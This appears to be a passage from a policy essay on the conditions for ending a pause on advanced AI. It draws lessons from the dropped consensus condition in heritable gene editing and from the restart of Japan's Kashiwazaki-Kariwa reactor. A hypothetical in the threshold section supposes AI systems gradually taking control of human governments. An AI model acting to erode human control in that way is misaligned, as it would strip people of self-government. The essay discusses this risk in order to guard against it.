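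The philosopher Françoise Baylis, one of the 12 organizers, admitted in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) to having no complete answer to how anyone would recognize such a consensus. One of the paper's models was a Navajo practice of talking until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their view worth pressing. Another was the Quaker idea that a group can be united without every member fully agreeing. Both come from communities whose members can meet and talk, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell when several billion people had stopped objecting.

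The condition did not last long. In February 2017, a committee set up by two of the four academies concluded that clinical trials should be permitted for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had moved from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it if scientists could determine those risks.

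In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A second summit was meeting in Hong Kong at the time, and its organizers condemned the experiment. But the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) proposed defining a path towards clinical trials, and its criteria included "attention to societal effects" in place of the consensus the earlier statement had required. Baylis's *Human Genome Editing* (2019) reports that Alta Charo, a law professor on the committee, called a global consensus "simply impossible" and asked whether people expected to calculate it by polling or voting. Within weeks of He's announcement, the presidents of three academies called for broad scientific consensus on how to proceed.

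In 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and other scientists tried to revive the condition. They proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the use internationally and found broad societal consensus at home. Macintosh (2022) explains in *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases* that national authorities would judge whether the consensus existed. The plan required more than a simple majority but didn't specify how much more.

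By the third summit, in 2023, the minimum conditions were reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and noted that public debate had not concluded, but did not make consensus a minimum condition. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024), in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, describe the same shift in international reports since 2015. Their Dutch project, which followed an earlier series of 27 public dialogues, aims to clarify where people's values differ and report the results to elected politicians. This is more achievable than finding a consensus, and it leaves the decision with people whom voters can remove.

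No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national dialogue in October 2026 ended without a decision. Safety is also unresolved, because scientists cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. But The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that a newer editing technique may make it possible to engineer embryos. In October, two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for standards backed by credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing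 advances*, 2026).

The consensus condition has never had a real test, because researchers have not met the safety condition, and that alone would have kept responsible clinics from going ahead. But it is a bad sign that later committees dropped the consensus condition within three years, before anyone had tried to satisfy it. If scientists announced in 2035 that superintelligence was safe, and no law said how to establish public buy-in, their institutions could decide just as quietly that a discussion was enough.

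### Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

In Japan, restarting a nuclear reactor takes a regulator's approval and, in practice, the consent of identifiable local authorities. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the country's reactors shut down, and a new Nuclear Regulation Authority had to approve each restart. No statute requires local consent, but power companies have safety agreements with local governments and in practice wait for the prefecture's governor and the host towns to agree. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that 15 of Japan's 54 reactors have restarted.

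Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata prefecture, has seven reactors and the largest capacity of any nuclear plant in the world. It belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | The plant's last working reactor, Unit 6, shuts down for inspection |
| September 2013 | TEPCO applies for a safety review of Units 6 and 7 |
| 27 December 2017 | The regulator approves both units |
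| 14 April 2021 | The regulator bars TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures |
| 27 December 2023 | The regulator lifts the ban |
| 18 April 2025 | Niigata's assembly rejects a referendum that about 143,000 residents had requested |
| 21 November 2025 | Governor Hideyo Hanazumi accepts the restart |
| 22 December 2025 | The assembly backs the governor's decision |
| 21 January 2026 | TEPCO restarts Unit 6, but soon shuts it down after an alarm |
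| 9 February 2026 | TEPCO starts Unit 6 again |
| April 2026 | Unit 6 returns to commercial operation |
| 26 November 2026 | TEPCO reports construction problems that put Unit 7's restart in doubt |

PINA's *Japan restarts nuclear power plant almost 15 years since Fukushima disaster* (2026) covers the January restart. A Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Японія повертається до ядерної програми після катастрофи на Фукусімі* (2026), describes the two latest steps and says the construction problems concern special emergency facilities.

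The regulator took a little over four years to approve the reactors, and the prefecture consented almost eight years after that. Some of the delay was TEPCO's fault. In September 2020 an employee entered the central control room with a colleague's identity card, and inspectors later learned that equipment for detecting intruders had been faulty. If the governor at the time had agreed to a restart in 2018, the plant could have been running with these problems. Residents had not discovered them, so this is an argument for delay more than for the public's judgement, but requiring a second approval does give more time for such problems to be found.

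Governor Hanazumi chose how to measure consent. In a survey that the prefecture published in 2025, about 60 percent of residents said the conditions for a restart were not in place. Hanazumi could have called a referendum but relied on the assembly, which had already rejected holding a referendum. Elected representatives are entitled to disagree with a survey, and they can weigh more than one question. But an official who picks the method after seeing public opinion has a great deal of control over the result, so opponents had good reason to want the method in writing before the regulator finished its work.

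It is also debatable whether the right people decided. About 420,000 people live within 30 km of the plant, many in towns that must prepare evacuation plans but have no recognized veto. Most of the electricity goes to the Tokyo region. TEPCO offered the prefecture about 100 billion yen over ten years. This looks like a bribe to some opponents, but fairness also seems to require compensation if Niigata takes a risk for Tokyo's benefit.

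Some problems fell outside both approvals. According to Yamaguchi, the cooling pool for Unit 6's spent fuel is 88 percent full, and Japan has no viable plan for permanent disposal. The regulator had judged the reactor's safety and the governor had judged local acceptance, so the national problem of waste disposal was left to others, though both could see it. Mass unemployment from AI might similarly go unaddressed if experts examined only alignment and voters were asked only whether they trusted the experts.

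### When the public never says yes

Macintosh argues that requiring consensus to end a moratorium can make it permanent. People tend to prefer what already exists and to remember bad news. In 1970s polls, 85 percent of respondents wanted to ban in vitro fertilization, but opinion changed as millions of healthy babies were born. A moratorium on gene editing prevents the healthy births that could change people's minds. Legislators may also fear that voters will blame them for one injured child but give them no credit for the children who avoid a disease.

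Whether the polls show a consensus depends on how much approval a consensus requires, and no threshold was stated. In 2018, 72 percent of Americans approved of changing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious condition present at birth, and in a 2020 survey 66 percent approved of changing a baby's genes for that purpose. Either figure would be a landslide in an election, but both would fall short if consensus meant three-quarters. The Lander plan asked for agreement on heritable editing in general as well as on the particular use. That is even harder to reach, because people who favour preventing a disease may fear designer babies.

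This objection is serious for AI, though the comparison with fertility treatment has limits. Doctors could offer in vitro fertilization to one couple and watch the result, while lifting a hold on AI might endanger everyone the first time. If the hold were set at a high level of capability, people could also keep using powerful AI every day, so they would not be judging it only from alarming headlines. Small, supervised increases in capability could give them more experience, though a good record with weaker systems would be less reliable evidence about stronger ones than one healthy birth is about the next.

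Carolyn Riley Chapman, a geneticist and bioethicist, doubts that a diverse society can ever reach consensus on heritable editing. In the Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, Chapman notes that people disagree even about the moral status of an embryo. Baylis replies there that societies have reached consensus before, on banning reproductive cloning and on limiting embryo research to the first 14 days. Both agreements imposed restrictions, so they are weak evidence that people could agree to lift a ban. Baylis accepts that someone would eventually have to claim a consensus existed and defend that claim.

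The best reply to the objection is to replace "consensus" with a pass-or-fail test. A law could require, for example, 60 percent support in a binding vote of a 500-member assembly within four months of the experts' finding. Finke warns that conditions that are easy to verify are often less accurate, and a vote is a crude measure of public opinion. But if everyone accepts the vote in advance, it is fairer to both sides than a perfect measure that nobody can apply.

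The law must also limit how often anyone can repeat the test. Suppose the test used a poll of 1,000 people instead, with the same 60 percent requirement, and true support was 58 percent. A single poll would reach 60 percent by luck about one time in ten. An agency that could commission five polls and use the highest result would succeed about 41 percent of the time.

Macintosh argues that the US Congress could not constitutionally require a two-thirds vote in a future Congress to repeal a moratorium, because one legislature cannot bind the next. A treaty would make such a rule harder to abandon, since a country that ignored it would have to answer to the other members.

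Another remedy is an expiry date, but it should apply to the public body's refusal and not, as in Finke's scheme, to the hold itself. A refusal would last a year, and a new vote would follow automatically if the expert finding still stood. If the public body failed to vote, the decision would pass to the legislature, which would also have a deadline. The hold would stay in place throughout, but nobody could prolong it by failing to act.

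### When each body blames the other

Sharing a decision can also make it unclear who is responsible for it. In July 2014, Japan's nuclear regulator found that the Sendai plant met its new standards, but its chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said he would not call the plant safe. The national government had promised to restart reactors that the regulator found safe, and local leaders wanted the national government to take responsibility. After an accident, the regulator, the national government and local leaders could each have blamed one of the others.

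Reviewers may also become careless if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. In the numerical example, suppose the experts' rate of wrong approvals rises from 20 to 35 percent because they know a public vote will follow, and the public body's rate rises from 40 to 60 percent because the experts' approval reassures it. Even with independent errors, 21 percent of unsafe plans would then pass, more than the 20 percent that careful experts would have approved on their own.

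Giving each body its own question would help. The experts would sign a statement of how likely each kind of catastrophe is, how uncertain they are and what evidence would change their minds. The public body would sign a separate statement of whether that risk is acceptable. If the risk turned out to be ten times higher than reported, the experts would be responsible for the failure. They should publish their estimate, with the value judgements behind it, before they learn how the public body is likely to vote.

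### When the threshold goes out of date

The advantage of setting a threshold in advance is that people choose it before they know which company or country stands to gain. But later evidence may reveal risks that the threshold doesn't cover. Suppose the public sets a limit of 1 percent on the chance of human extinction. Ten years later, experts put that chance at 0.5 percent but find a 10 percent chance that people will gradually lose control of their governments to AI systems and never recover it. A plan to resume development would pass, although many of the people who chose the limit would have been horrified by it.

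The evidence may also be too imprecise to show whether the threshold is met. An estimate of 0.3 to 3 percent includes values on both sides of a 1 percent threshold, so the law should specify in advance which figure in the range counts. Using the highest figure would be cautious and would give developers a reason to fund research that narrows the range.

A public body could also review the threshold every few years, and tightening it should be easier than loosening it. If experts discovered a kind of harm that the threshold did not cover, they could suspend the threshold at once and refer the matter back. Any loosening would need a public vote and take effect only a year later, so that nobody could relax the threshold to suit a plan already under review.

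A year could be too long to wait if a hidden project were about to overtake everyone who had observed the pause. An assembly already in session could hear such a case within weeks, but it would have to rely on intelligence reports it could not check, from governments that might want development to resume.
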